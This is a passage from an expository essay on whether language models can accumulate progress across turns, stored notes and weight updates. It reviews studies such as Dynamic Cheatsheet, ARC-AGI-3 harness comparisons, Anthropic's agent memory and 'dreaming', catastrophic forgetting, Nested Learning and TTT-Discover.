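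The poor results for alternative methods do not mean that models cannot change their approach. The instruction gave no reason for abandoning the previous method, which might have been correct, and the model had to infer the original problem from its own answer. Tao's mathematicians change their approach because they know what went wrong with the last one. Claude had that kind of information after exploration 25, and its change of approach was productive. Javaji and colleagues did not test an instruction that explained what had failed.

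In programming tasks, further turns usually made the code worse. With one instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's first answers passed the tests 90% of the time, but success rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, its code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Part of the decline may come from the set-up, since a model that cannot see the task may drop a detail that the tests require. In the tasks on scientific ideas, most of the change came in the first few turns. When asked for more novelty, Llama produced final texts over 16 times as long as its first, but few of their phrases were new. The amount of text in the context window is therefore a poor measure of progress, even when each turn starts from the last.

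### Two copies of the same model

Tao described cumulative work as involving two people who test each other's ideas. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model works as well with a copy of itself as it does alone. Each copy received a map of a 6×6 maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move, but they could describe the maze however they liked. For comparison, a single model received both incomplete maps and solved the maze alone.

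Almost all of the 32 models did reliably worse on mazes when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The score was roughly the share of the route completed. Pairs of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 0.88, and pairs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39, although both models could solve such mazes alone.

Everything the copies had told each other was still in the conversation, so forgetting does not explain the drop. A more common problem was that they had not agreed on what their messages meant. In one run, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The mismatch did not show up at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way. Across many runs, Davidson and colleagues found a statistical link between establishing such common ground and finishing the maze.

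The opening message made a large difference. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In one example where GPT-4.1 mini wrote first, o3 partly copied its partner's style and planned one move at a time instead of first working out the whole map.

Davidson and colleagues used this in a remedy they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening of the conversation and a weaker model then takes its place. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two weaker models. The message could not have given away the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. In it, o3 set out a coordinate system, listed the known cells and asked for the missing ones. The longer the weaker models had already been talking when o3 joined, the less it helped.

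So the weaker models could build on a good start that they had not produced. This matters for partial progress in general, since a lemma with unclear notation or missing assumptions is of little use to later steps. But a maze is a very small problem, most of these models date from 2025, and two agents with different maps face a difficulty that one model rereading its own work does not.

The odds of disagreement were also about 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models, so a fresh copy used as a critic may accept the same error. Two different models can work well together when a person directs them. In a later revision, Knuth reports that Keston Aquino-Michaels used a GPT model and a Claude model, which shared data, to find another rule for odd $m$ and a simpler one for even $m$.

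### Keeping a record while learning a game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a better test of whether a record helps during a task. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal, and later levels often add new rules. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people, so a system that rediscovers a rule loses points.

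*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system for these games that writes a Python program to predict what each action will do, and corrects the program whenever a prediction fails. The system also counts the observed effects of actions on each type of object, and explores where those effects are uncertain. It keeps notes in English about tentative explanations, rejected ones and open questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the public games with the full system and 1.5% on its own.

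That difference can't be credited to the notes alone, because the system adds much else. Without the statistical record, for example, it scored 58.2%. To isolate the effect of the notes, Courtis and colleagues ran one demanding game five times with them and five times without. The runs without notes kept the observations and the saved programs, but with the programs' comments removed. With notes, the system cleared the third level in 217 actions on average, compared with 438 without. It also used about half as many tokens (33 million against 64 million).

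Individual runs varied widely around these averages. With notes, the five runs took between 169 and 277 actions. Three of the runs without notes took 249, 268 and 289, which is not much worse, but the other two took 626 and 756. In this small sample, the notes helped mainly by preventing very bad runs. A separate comparison gave every version the same observations, so better choices of action could not explain the result. The programs written with notes correctly predicted 84% of unseen transitions on average, compared with 67% for those written without notes, again with a wide spread.

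One of the notes recorded that a gate switches between two positions each time something presses a plate. It also explained the system's earlier rule, which was that the gate stayed open. In the earlier levels nothing had pressed the plate twice in the relevant way, so the observations fitted both rules. The corrected program contains the new rule but not the reason for the change. In the runs without notes, the system had to reconstruct such reasons from the raw observations when it made later revisions.

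OPINE-World clears the context of its program-writing agent at each stage, so the agent's notes pass between short sessions within a single game. Knuth's example used a file for a similar purpose. In both cases, the notes are for use within the same task, which makes them easier to write than notes that will be useful for a different one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a more dramatic but less controlled comparison. On a non-public set of games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter instead preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

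The 37-point gap does not isolate the effect of better memory. The adapter introduced preserved reasoning and compaction together, so their separate contributions are unknown. Reasoning effort also differed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra ran at maximum effort on the Standard harness and at high effort on the adapter. This difference probably did not cause the adapter's advantage, because Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. On the cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster, as one would expect if Astra was reusing earlier work instead of repeating it.

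OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were again retained reasoning and compaction. With both on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own harness favourably, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

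These results complicate Tao's observation about partial progress, because a model may seem unable to build on its work when the harness has discarded the reasoning behind it, and may do much better when the harness keeps that reasoning. However, a game responds to every action and has fairly few rules, so a wrong belief soon leads to a failed prediction. A wrong belief about an open problem in mathematics can go unnoticed for the whole session, and keeping the reasoning would keep that belief too.

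## Notes carried from one session to the next

Before a lesson from one session can help in a later one, the model has to write it down, and the model or the harness has to select it as worth keeping and store it. In the later session, the harness has to retrieve the lesson and the model has to apply it. A lesson that was wrong or has gone out of date also needs revising, because it can be harmful if left unchanged.

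A simple lesson comes from Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24. With 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Language models make many mistakes when they look for such combinations by hand, but a short program can try every combination almost instantly, so the lesson is to write that program once and keep it.

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 of these puzzles, one after another. With an ordinary prompt, it solved 10% of them. When it could keep notes from one puzzle to the next, it wrote the program early on, saved it, reused it for almost every later puzzle, and solved 99%.

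### How the program got into the notes

Dynamic Cheatsheet never changes the model's weights. The model receives problem number $i$, written $x_i$, along with the current notes $M_i$, and produces an answer $\tilde{y}_i$. A second request then asks the same model to act as a curator. It reads the old notes, the problem and the answer, and writes the notes for the next problem:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

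The curator's instructions are to keep whatever seems correct and general, fix or delete entries that have turned out badly, and keep the page short. Nobody gives it the right answers, so it has to judge whether a method worked. Judging is easy in Game of 24, where anyone can check that an expression equals 24, and much harder for a competition problem whose answer is a number it doesn't already know.

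Another version adds a search. Before the model answers a new problem, the harness finds the three most similar earlier problems and the model's answers to them. The curator uses these to rewrite the notes, and the model then works from the rewritten notes.

### How much the notes added

Besides the notes, Dynamic Cheatsheet's prompt contains detailed advice on solving problems and on writing and running Python code. That advice could raise scores by itself, so Suzgun and colleagues ran a control with the same prompt but the notes left blank throughout. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, as percentages of problems solved.

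| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Full prompt, blank notes | Notes | Notes and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24 | Claude | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Missing operators | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Missing operators | Claude | 44.8 | 56.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Claude | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
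| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| Graduate-level science | Claude | 59.6 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Engineering | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

(The missing-operators test asks for the signs that make a line such as "1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6" true.)

Claude's score on the 2024 AIME more than doubled, but half of that gain also appeared in the control, which used blank notes, as did about two-thirds of its gain on the larger set of 133 AIME problems. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its notes on those 133 problems and did worse with them in engineering. The remaining large effects are in Game of 24 and the missing-operators test, where one program solves every problem. Scoring 99% on Game of 24 shows that a system can keep a single very useful discovery, but research would require it to keep many smaller ones, most of which apply only occasionally.

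Claude scored 14% on Game of 24 because it never saved a general method that it could retrieve in later attempts. It had the same opportunity to keep notes, but it continued to do the arithmetic by hand.

More computation might also explain the gains on the AIME. On the 2024 exam, Claude used an average of 1,831 tokens per problem with notes and 494 with a blank page. Suzgun and colleagues compared the notes with majority voting, in which the model answers each problem three times from a blank page and submits the most common answer. This uses about 1,480 tokens per problem. Claude solved 33.3% of the problems with voting and 50% with notes. This is some evidence of real accumulation, because the AIME problems are all different and Claude did better with notes than when it used a similar number of tokens on fresh attempts. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is five problems.

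The models that already reasoned at length before answering benefited least. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed minimal or inconsistent gains, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute partly to their long, wordy solutions. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 2025 results may not carry over to them.

### Choosing what to write down

A model has to decide what to record before it is clear what it will need. *The components of agent memory*, which Anthropic published on November 6th, 2026, starts from this problem and compares the notes that two of the company's models made while playing Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player wins badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model could write anything in a folder and read it back later.

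Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a report in a Hungarian science magazine, compares two models' notes and progress after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, had won one badge and had nearly a million characters of notes in 413 files across 225 folders. It often opened a separate file for each battle, item or character. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had won four badges and had about 43,000 characters of notes in ten files.

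Much of what Sonnet 3.7 recorded soon became outdated as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time tidying its notes. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything it could read from the screen, such as its money or its position on the map, and saved the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out. Its notes came to about 11,000 tokens, which a model can easily reread in full, compared with about 250,000 for Sonnet 3.7.

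The comparison doesn't show that better notes led to the extra badges, because the two models were released more than a year apart and Fable 5 may be better at reading the screen, planning a route and fighting battles. It might have won four badges without notes. To separate the two effects, each model would have to play with the other's notes or with an empty folder. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, adds that the figures come from one game per model, described by the company that makes both, and are no substitute for a statistical comparison.

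Another experiment in the same study avoids this problem by testing each model with and without memory. It used database questions from CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning from experience. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a report on a Chinese technology site, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without. Memory raised each model's average by more than 0.18, while the two models stayed within about 0.01 of each other in both conditions.

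So notes can help the newest models substantially, at least when the later questions resemble the earlier ones. The same report mentions that the stronger models developed their own routine of reflecting on a failure, testing a possible explanation, and only then writing down a rule. Testing matters for selecting notes as well as for writing them, since an untested guess looks just like a fact once it is in a file.

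### Storing a lesson without losing part of it

A harness could keep everything instead of selecting what to save. Suzgun and colleagues tried this on the AIME by pasting every previous problem and answer into the prompt. Claude solved 26.7% of the 2024 problems, barely more than with a plain prompt and far below the 50% it reached with curated notes. GPT-4o dropped from 20% to 13.3%. The prompt contained all the useful methods along with every wrong answer.

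Rewriting the notes carries the opposite risk. Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator has to reproduce the entire page each time, including the parts that have not changed. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote that the earlier content was preserved instead of copying it, so the next session received only that remark.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case that they call context collapse. They had a model repeatedly rewrite its notes while it worked through AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. Their remedy is to store the notes as separate entries. The model proposes small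 additions and corrections, and ordinary software merges them into the rest, so the model never has to copy out a lesson that it isn't changing.

Smaller losses are harder to notice than a collapse. Damage to the Game of 24 program would probably be noticed, because a damaged program usually stops working. But a sentence of advice can lose a condition and still read well. A summary lost a caveat this way during a long research run on the Grothendieck constant. In mathematics, dropping a hypothesis can make a true lemma false.

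Commercial systems guard against such losses by keeping a history. Anthropic logs every change to a memory store, so a developer can see which agent and session a note came from. A developer can also make a shared store read-only for some agents, so that an error in one session cannot damage the notes the others use. These measures make a bad note easier to trace and undo, but someone still has to suspect that it is bad.

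Stored notes also let the harness delete other text from the context window. In its description of context management, Anthropic gives the example of a programming agent whose harness clears old test results while a file preserves what the agent learned from them. On the company's internal test of long search tasks, using both methods improved performance by 39% over the baseline. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of clearing text, and it comes from the company that sells the product.

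### Finding the right note

GPT-4o's notes on Game of 24 fit on a page, so the harness could include all of them every time. With a larger store, the harness has to choose which notes to include, often before the model has started on the problem. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports on an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test but loaded only six entries before each one. When a puzzle came back and its rule was in the store, the rule was among those six in 40 of 154 cases (26%). In the other cases, the model never saw the rule it needed, even though the framework had written, selected and stored it.

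Searching by similarity can also retrieve material that makes results worse. In one of Suzgun and colleagues' comparisons, the harness skipped the curator and pasted in the three most similar earlier problems with the model's own answers. GPT-4o then solved only 6% of the Game of 24 puzzles, fewer than it solved with no notes, probably because most of those answers were failed attempts at arithmetic by hand, which it imitated. With the same method, Claude scored 39.1% on the 133 AIME problems, close to the 40.6% it reached with curated notes and search. Distilling general lessons therefore added very little to the raw examples on those problems.

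Another approach is to organise the store so that the model can navigate it by itself. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it acquired in May 2026. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) puts their total length at around 420 million tokens, thousands of times more than the context windows in common use a year or two ago. Over 128 sessions, Claude read the documents and built a wiki of linked pages, which it extended and corrected as it went. The researchers then tested how well a model could answer 25 questions using the wiki.

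The model met 13% of the requirements for a good answer with a wiki built in two sessions, and 48% with one built in 128 sessions. Much of the rise probably comes from coverage rather than learning, since a wiki made in two sessions could describe only a small part of such a collection. Claude was also organising information from other people's documents, which is a different task from learning from its own successes and failures.

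Ordinary search did slightly better than the finished wiki. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary of the study on a Korean programmers' forum, gives scores of 53% for search alone and 61% for search and the wiki together, both with Claude Opus 5. Adding the wiki therefore raised the score by eight percentage points, on a test of only 25 questions. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki had no clear benefit. Building and maintaining the wiki also took extra computation, which should count against it in a fair comparison.

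The wiki seems to be more useful for questions whose answers combine several documents. Portfolio reports that, in a test on papers about company mergers, Claude answered 87% of these questions correctly with its wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly. A mathematician would want a research notebook to record similar connections, because a lemma may matter for how it relates to an attempt that failed three weeks earlier.

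A model can also fail to combine pieces of information even when all of them are in its context. *From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MemoryCode, a benchmark that simulates a series of conversations between a mentor and a new programmer. Simple instructions, such as a rule for naming variables, appear among irrelevant talk, and some later change. The tested models could follow any one instruction on its own, but even GPT-4o did much worse when it had to gather the instructions from many sessions. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and this weakness may have shrunk. The result still shows that following an instruction and keeping track of a long series of them are separate abilities.

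### Applying a lesson to a different problem

The Game of 24 program is easy to apply because every puzzle has the same form. Stored lemmas better show what happens in mathematics. Several systems have tried to build libraries of them, on the theory that a lemma proved for one theorem will shorten the proof of another. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that had reported higher accuracy from such libraries. LEGO-Prover stored lemmas in Isabelle, a language for formal proof, and TroVE stored Python functions for solving competition problems.

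They found that the systems hardly ever reused anything in their libraries. Further experiments suggested that accuracy rose mostly because the systems gave the model extra attempts, either to correct its mistakes or to produce several answers and choose the most common one. The finding concerns two early systems and collections of unrelated competition problems, which have few lemmas in common. A single research project should offer more opportunities for reuse, because its problems are related.

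A model also needs some ability of its own to benefit from a lesson. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME when it had notes and search. Suzgun and colleagues say small models benefit less because they solve too few problems to collect many good methods, and because they are worse at recognising which method fits a new problem. When a stronger model supplied the notes, the results were mixed.

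Notes can influence a model in unintended ways. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about their views before and after long discussions or reading. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of conversation about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4, a model from xAI, shifted by 27.2% on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. When the models' choices between tools implied a belief, those choices tended to shift in the same direction.

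These experiments changed the text within a single context, but a harness that loads old notes at the start of a session exposes the model to accumulated text in much the same way. If a research project's notes contain 40 attempts to prove a conjecture and none to disprove it, a new session may start out more confident in the conjecture than the evidence warrants. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on open problems, so it is only a plausible risk.

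### Correcting a note that was wrong

An out-of-date note can be worse than none. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory. A simple rule that the latest entry replaces earlier ones also scored 0.21. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on long-running agents, which found that researchers had paid much more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or discarding it.

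In Anthropic's Pokémon experiments, a wrong note repeatedly misled Claude. The player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. Claude used a building near the western entrance, where players can heal their Pokémon, as a landmark. But it had written down that the building was on the eastern side of the mountain, so each time it walked out of the door, it concluded that it had already crossed the cave.

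According to Qubit, in the run with the wrong note, Claude went over the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side of the cave. The researchers then started again from the same notes, but first had a model check them against the complete session log and correct the mistake it found. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

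This comparison is more informative than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because the two runs began with the same folder apart from one correction. But it includes only one run of each kind, and Anthropic chose it as an illustration. Three falls from the same ledge should have raised doubts about the landmark, yet Claude did not go back to check the note while playing. A separate session whose only job was to look for mistakes found the error.

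Anthropic calls this kind of consolidation "dreaming". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and updates an agent's memories. The model does this by reading files and writing new ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the process at a developer conference on May 6th, 2026. It resembles what researchers at the software company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, had already named sleep-time compute, in which a model uses the idle time between requests to reorganise the information it has.

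The Decoder's article *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes the procedure. A developer chooses a memory store and can also include up to 100 past sessions. The model reads them, removes duplicate and outdated entries, and extracts information such as recurring errors and methods that have worked. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Keeping the original is a sensible precaution against context collapse, because the developer can return to the old notes if the new ones are worse.

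Dreaming works best when the log contains better evidence than the notes. The Pokémon log recorded where the building was, so a careful reader could check the location, but a log of mathematical work consists largely of the model's own reasoning. By comparing the notes with the log, a reviewing model could find that a summary had dropped a hypothesis from a lemma, but it wouldn't learn that the original proof was wrong unless it found the error independently or the session had included a formal check. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the author might even make the notes worse by turning a tentative remark into a firm rule.

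### Whether the notes are the model's own learning

GPT-4o's weights did not change over 100 puzzles. Deleting the notes would have returned its score to about 19%. Whether it learned to solve Game of 24 depends partly on whether the learner is the model alone or the model together with its notes.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for counting a notebook as part of a person's memory in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in hers. He always has it with him, can consult it easily,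 and trusts it without further thought.

By this standard, an agent whose harness always loads a short page of notes has a reasonable claim to have learned what is on the page, while the claim is much weaker for an agent that gets the right rule in 40 cases out of 154. Anthropic's definition of agent memory fits this view. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) explains that the company uses the term for knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, and explicitly excludes changes to the weights. The standard is also practical for someone running a research project, who needs the next session to get further.

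The opposing view is that Otto's notebook contains a fact, whereas learning mathematics means acquiring a skill. Anyone who can read a written address has almost everything they need to use it, but someone reading a proof technique still has to recognise when it applies and adapt it when it doesn't quite fit. On this view, a model with a good file is like a student who brings a formula sheet to an exam. The student may score higher, but taking away the sheet would show how much of the improvement was their own. It also seems odd to credit GPT-4o with a skill that a developer could give to another model in a second by copying a file.

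That last argument is weaker than it looks, since a developer can also copy a model's weights. The distinction between facts and skills is also less sharp than either side needs. A note such as "test small cases before looking for a general proof" is general advice rather than a fact about one problem, and a model that followed it might do better on problems quite unlike those it came from. Claude got four more answers right on the 2024 AIME with notes than with a blank page, which may be a small example. In Continual-ARC, however, stored programs helped with familiar rules but made no clear difference on unfamiliar ones. If notes regularly improved a system's work on unfamiliar problems, it would be hard to say what skill was still missing. So far, the largest gains come from tasks where each problem closely resembles the last, and a formula sheet is enough for those.

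## Training the model on what its sessions produced

A session changes a model only if someone trains the model on what the session produced. Suppose a model spends a night on a conjecture, proves two lemmas, and follows a promising approach for six hours before finding out why it fails. To get any of this into the weights, a developer has to keep the record, choose what is worth learning from it, train the model on that, and make sure the model can still do what it could before.

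Keeping only the finished lemmas would lose the reason the approach failed, while keeping the whole record would preserve hours of wrong steps. If the developer then trains the model to imitate the record, the model learns the wrong steps too. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by scoring what the model writes. In a simple version, the model makes several attempts at a problem $x$. An attempt $y$ that earns the reward $R$ changes the weights by

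$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward of the attempts, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the last factor is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The update makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. The reward covers the whole attempt, so a good lemma in a failed proof becomes less likely along with the errors around it. If every attempt at an open problem counts as a failure, every $R$ equals $\bar R$ and the weights don't change.

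### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model only on new material can destroy its old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Training it to output 2 for (1, 1) raises both weights to 1. The developer then trains it to output 3 for (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this output because $x_2$ is 0, so only the first weight changes, rising to 3. The model now correctly outputs 3 for (1, 0), but it outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

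The model could have answered both questions correctly with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$. Training didn't reach those weights because the second round included no penalty for getting the old question wrong.

IBM sorts the usual remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which here gives the weights 3 and −1. For a large model, this means storing old data and processing it again. Regularisation makes it harder to change weights that matter for old tasks, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation of 2017. Here both weights matter equally to the old question, and a moderate penalty for moving them could leave the first weight at 2, with each answer wrong by 1. The third group adds capacity for new skills.

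Developers often use a version of this last idea, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a 4,000 by 4,000 block of weights, the add-on might be the product of two thin matrices with 256,000 numbers in total, compared with 16 million in the full block. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. But according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, LoRA works for small updates and can't handle larger changes in skill. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that it is worse in larger language models.

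### Tao's 0.001%

The usual way an old session could affect the weights is by becoming part of the next model's training data. Tao remarked that a session might become 0.001% of that data, but this figure is probably far too high for a single session. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, almost 800 times GPT-4o's context window. A small share can still have a large effect, because a developer can repeat valuable examples, and an idea that leads to a published theorem will reappear in papers, lectures and forum posts.

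Developers update their models in large batches before release. If the next model comes out in September, training on a lemma from a March session can't help in April, whereas a stored note can help the same evening. Someone who finds a mistake in a note can delete it, but can't trace a mistaken lemma to a single weight in a trained model. Training also tends to lose detail. It will probably preserve a method that appears in thousands of transcripts, but it may lose the hypothesis that made one lemma true.

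Losing detail could help a model generalise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that compressing what they learn helps people generalise. If he is right, training on many sessions might be a poor way to preserve a particular lemma but a good way to develop a sense of what is provable, which Tao says mathematicians acquire.

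### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, aims to let a model keep learning after its release. It compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. Nearly all language models are transformers, which combine attention with feedforward layers that hold much of the model's long-term knowledge. Attention responds to every new token, while the feedforward layers stop changing after training. The paper describes attention as having an update frequency of infinity and the feedforward layers a frequency of zero, and proposes using frequencies in between as well.

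Hope, a prototype by Behrouz and colleagues, replaces the usual feedforward layer with several blocks that update at different rates, which they call a continuum memory system. For example, one block might change every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and a third every million. The fastest block adapts to the current argument but soon loses it as new text arrives, while the slowest hardly reacts to any one passage and so retains what keeps recurring. They argue that such a model can partly recover knowledge it has forgotten, because the blocks forget at different speeds.

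Hope's other main component learns during training how to turn data into changes to its own weights. Engineers normally choose this update rule before training begins. Hope builds on Titans, an earlier Google design in which a small memory module changes its own weights whenever it receives surprising input.

IBM reports that Hope beat a standard transformer and several other designs on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. It also did better than models such as Mamba 2 at finding a planted fact in a long text. The continual-learning tests involved learning a new language, learning new categories one group at a time, and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. Hope is meant to retain what it learns, because its slow blocks carry over into later text. But these tests measure whether a model can add and keep knowledge, not whether work on one hard problem would help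 it with another.

Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that Hope's results suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce forgetting, but do not resolve the problem. He also objected that companies trust a model partly because its behavior stays the same from day to day, and a model that kept learning could behave differently for each user. Transformer adds that if every piece of user feedback changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

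### Training on one problem while solving it

People learn about a problem while they are trying to solve it. *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience* (Lee, 2024) describes how Steve Newman, a former International Mathematical Olympiad contestant, solved a problem from the 2024 competition. He noticed a pattern and tried to prove it, then worked through more examples and found that it was false. By then he understood the problem better, and he went on to find more general patterns that held.

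Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, try to give a language model something similar by training it on the very problem it is working on. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and repeats this cycle 50 times:

1. The harness chooses eight earlier solutions from its store, which at the start contains only random or basic ones.
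2. The model writes 64 attempts to improve on each, or 512 in all.
3. A program scores the attempts, and the harness adds them to the store.
4. The harness updates a LoRA add-on once, using all 512 scores, and the next cycle uses the updated model.

A full run costs about $500. The cycle resembles the evolutionary searches that keep good candidates while the model stays the same, except that the last step here also changes the model.

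The update differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. For each starting solution, TTT-Discover trains the model to increase

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where the average is over the model's attempts. Suppose one version of the model always earns a reward of 0.6, while another earns 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the reliable version, whose average is 0.6 rather than 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, $J_\beta$ is 6 for the reliable version and about 7.7 for the erratic one, so the training favours occasional brilliance. TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because a value that is too high early on makes the training unstable.

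The harness chooses starting solutions on the same principle. It ranks each stored solution by the best result that has come from it rather than the average, and gives a bonus to solutions it has rarely tried.

For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the unchanged model 25,600 independent attempts at each problem, the same number as in a full run. In the mathematical problems, the model must find a function that gives a better bound on some constant. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, for instance, the task is to divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. The last row gives the running time, in microseconds, of a program for NVIDIA's H100 chip.

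| Problem | Better if | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| H100 program | lower | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |

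Independent attempts beat the previous record on the minimum overlap problem by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin. But on the chip program, the best of 25,600 independent attempts was more than four times slower than TTT-Discover's. TTT-Discover did better in every row, so its later attempts benefited from its earlier ones.

The benefit of updating the weights is harder to isolate because TTT-Discover also reuses its earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search that reuses solutions with fixed weights, and it did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematical problems. But they acknowledge that OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off when the context window ran out. TTT-Discover also used extra computation for training.

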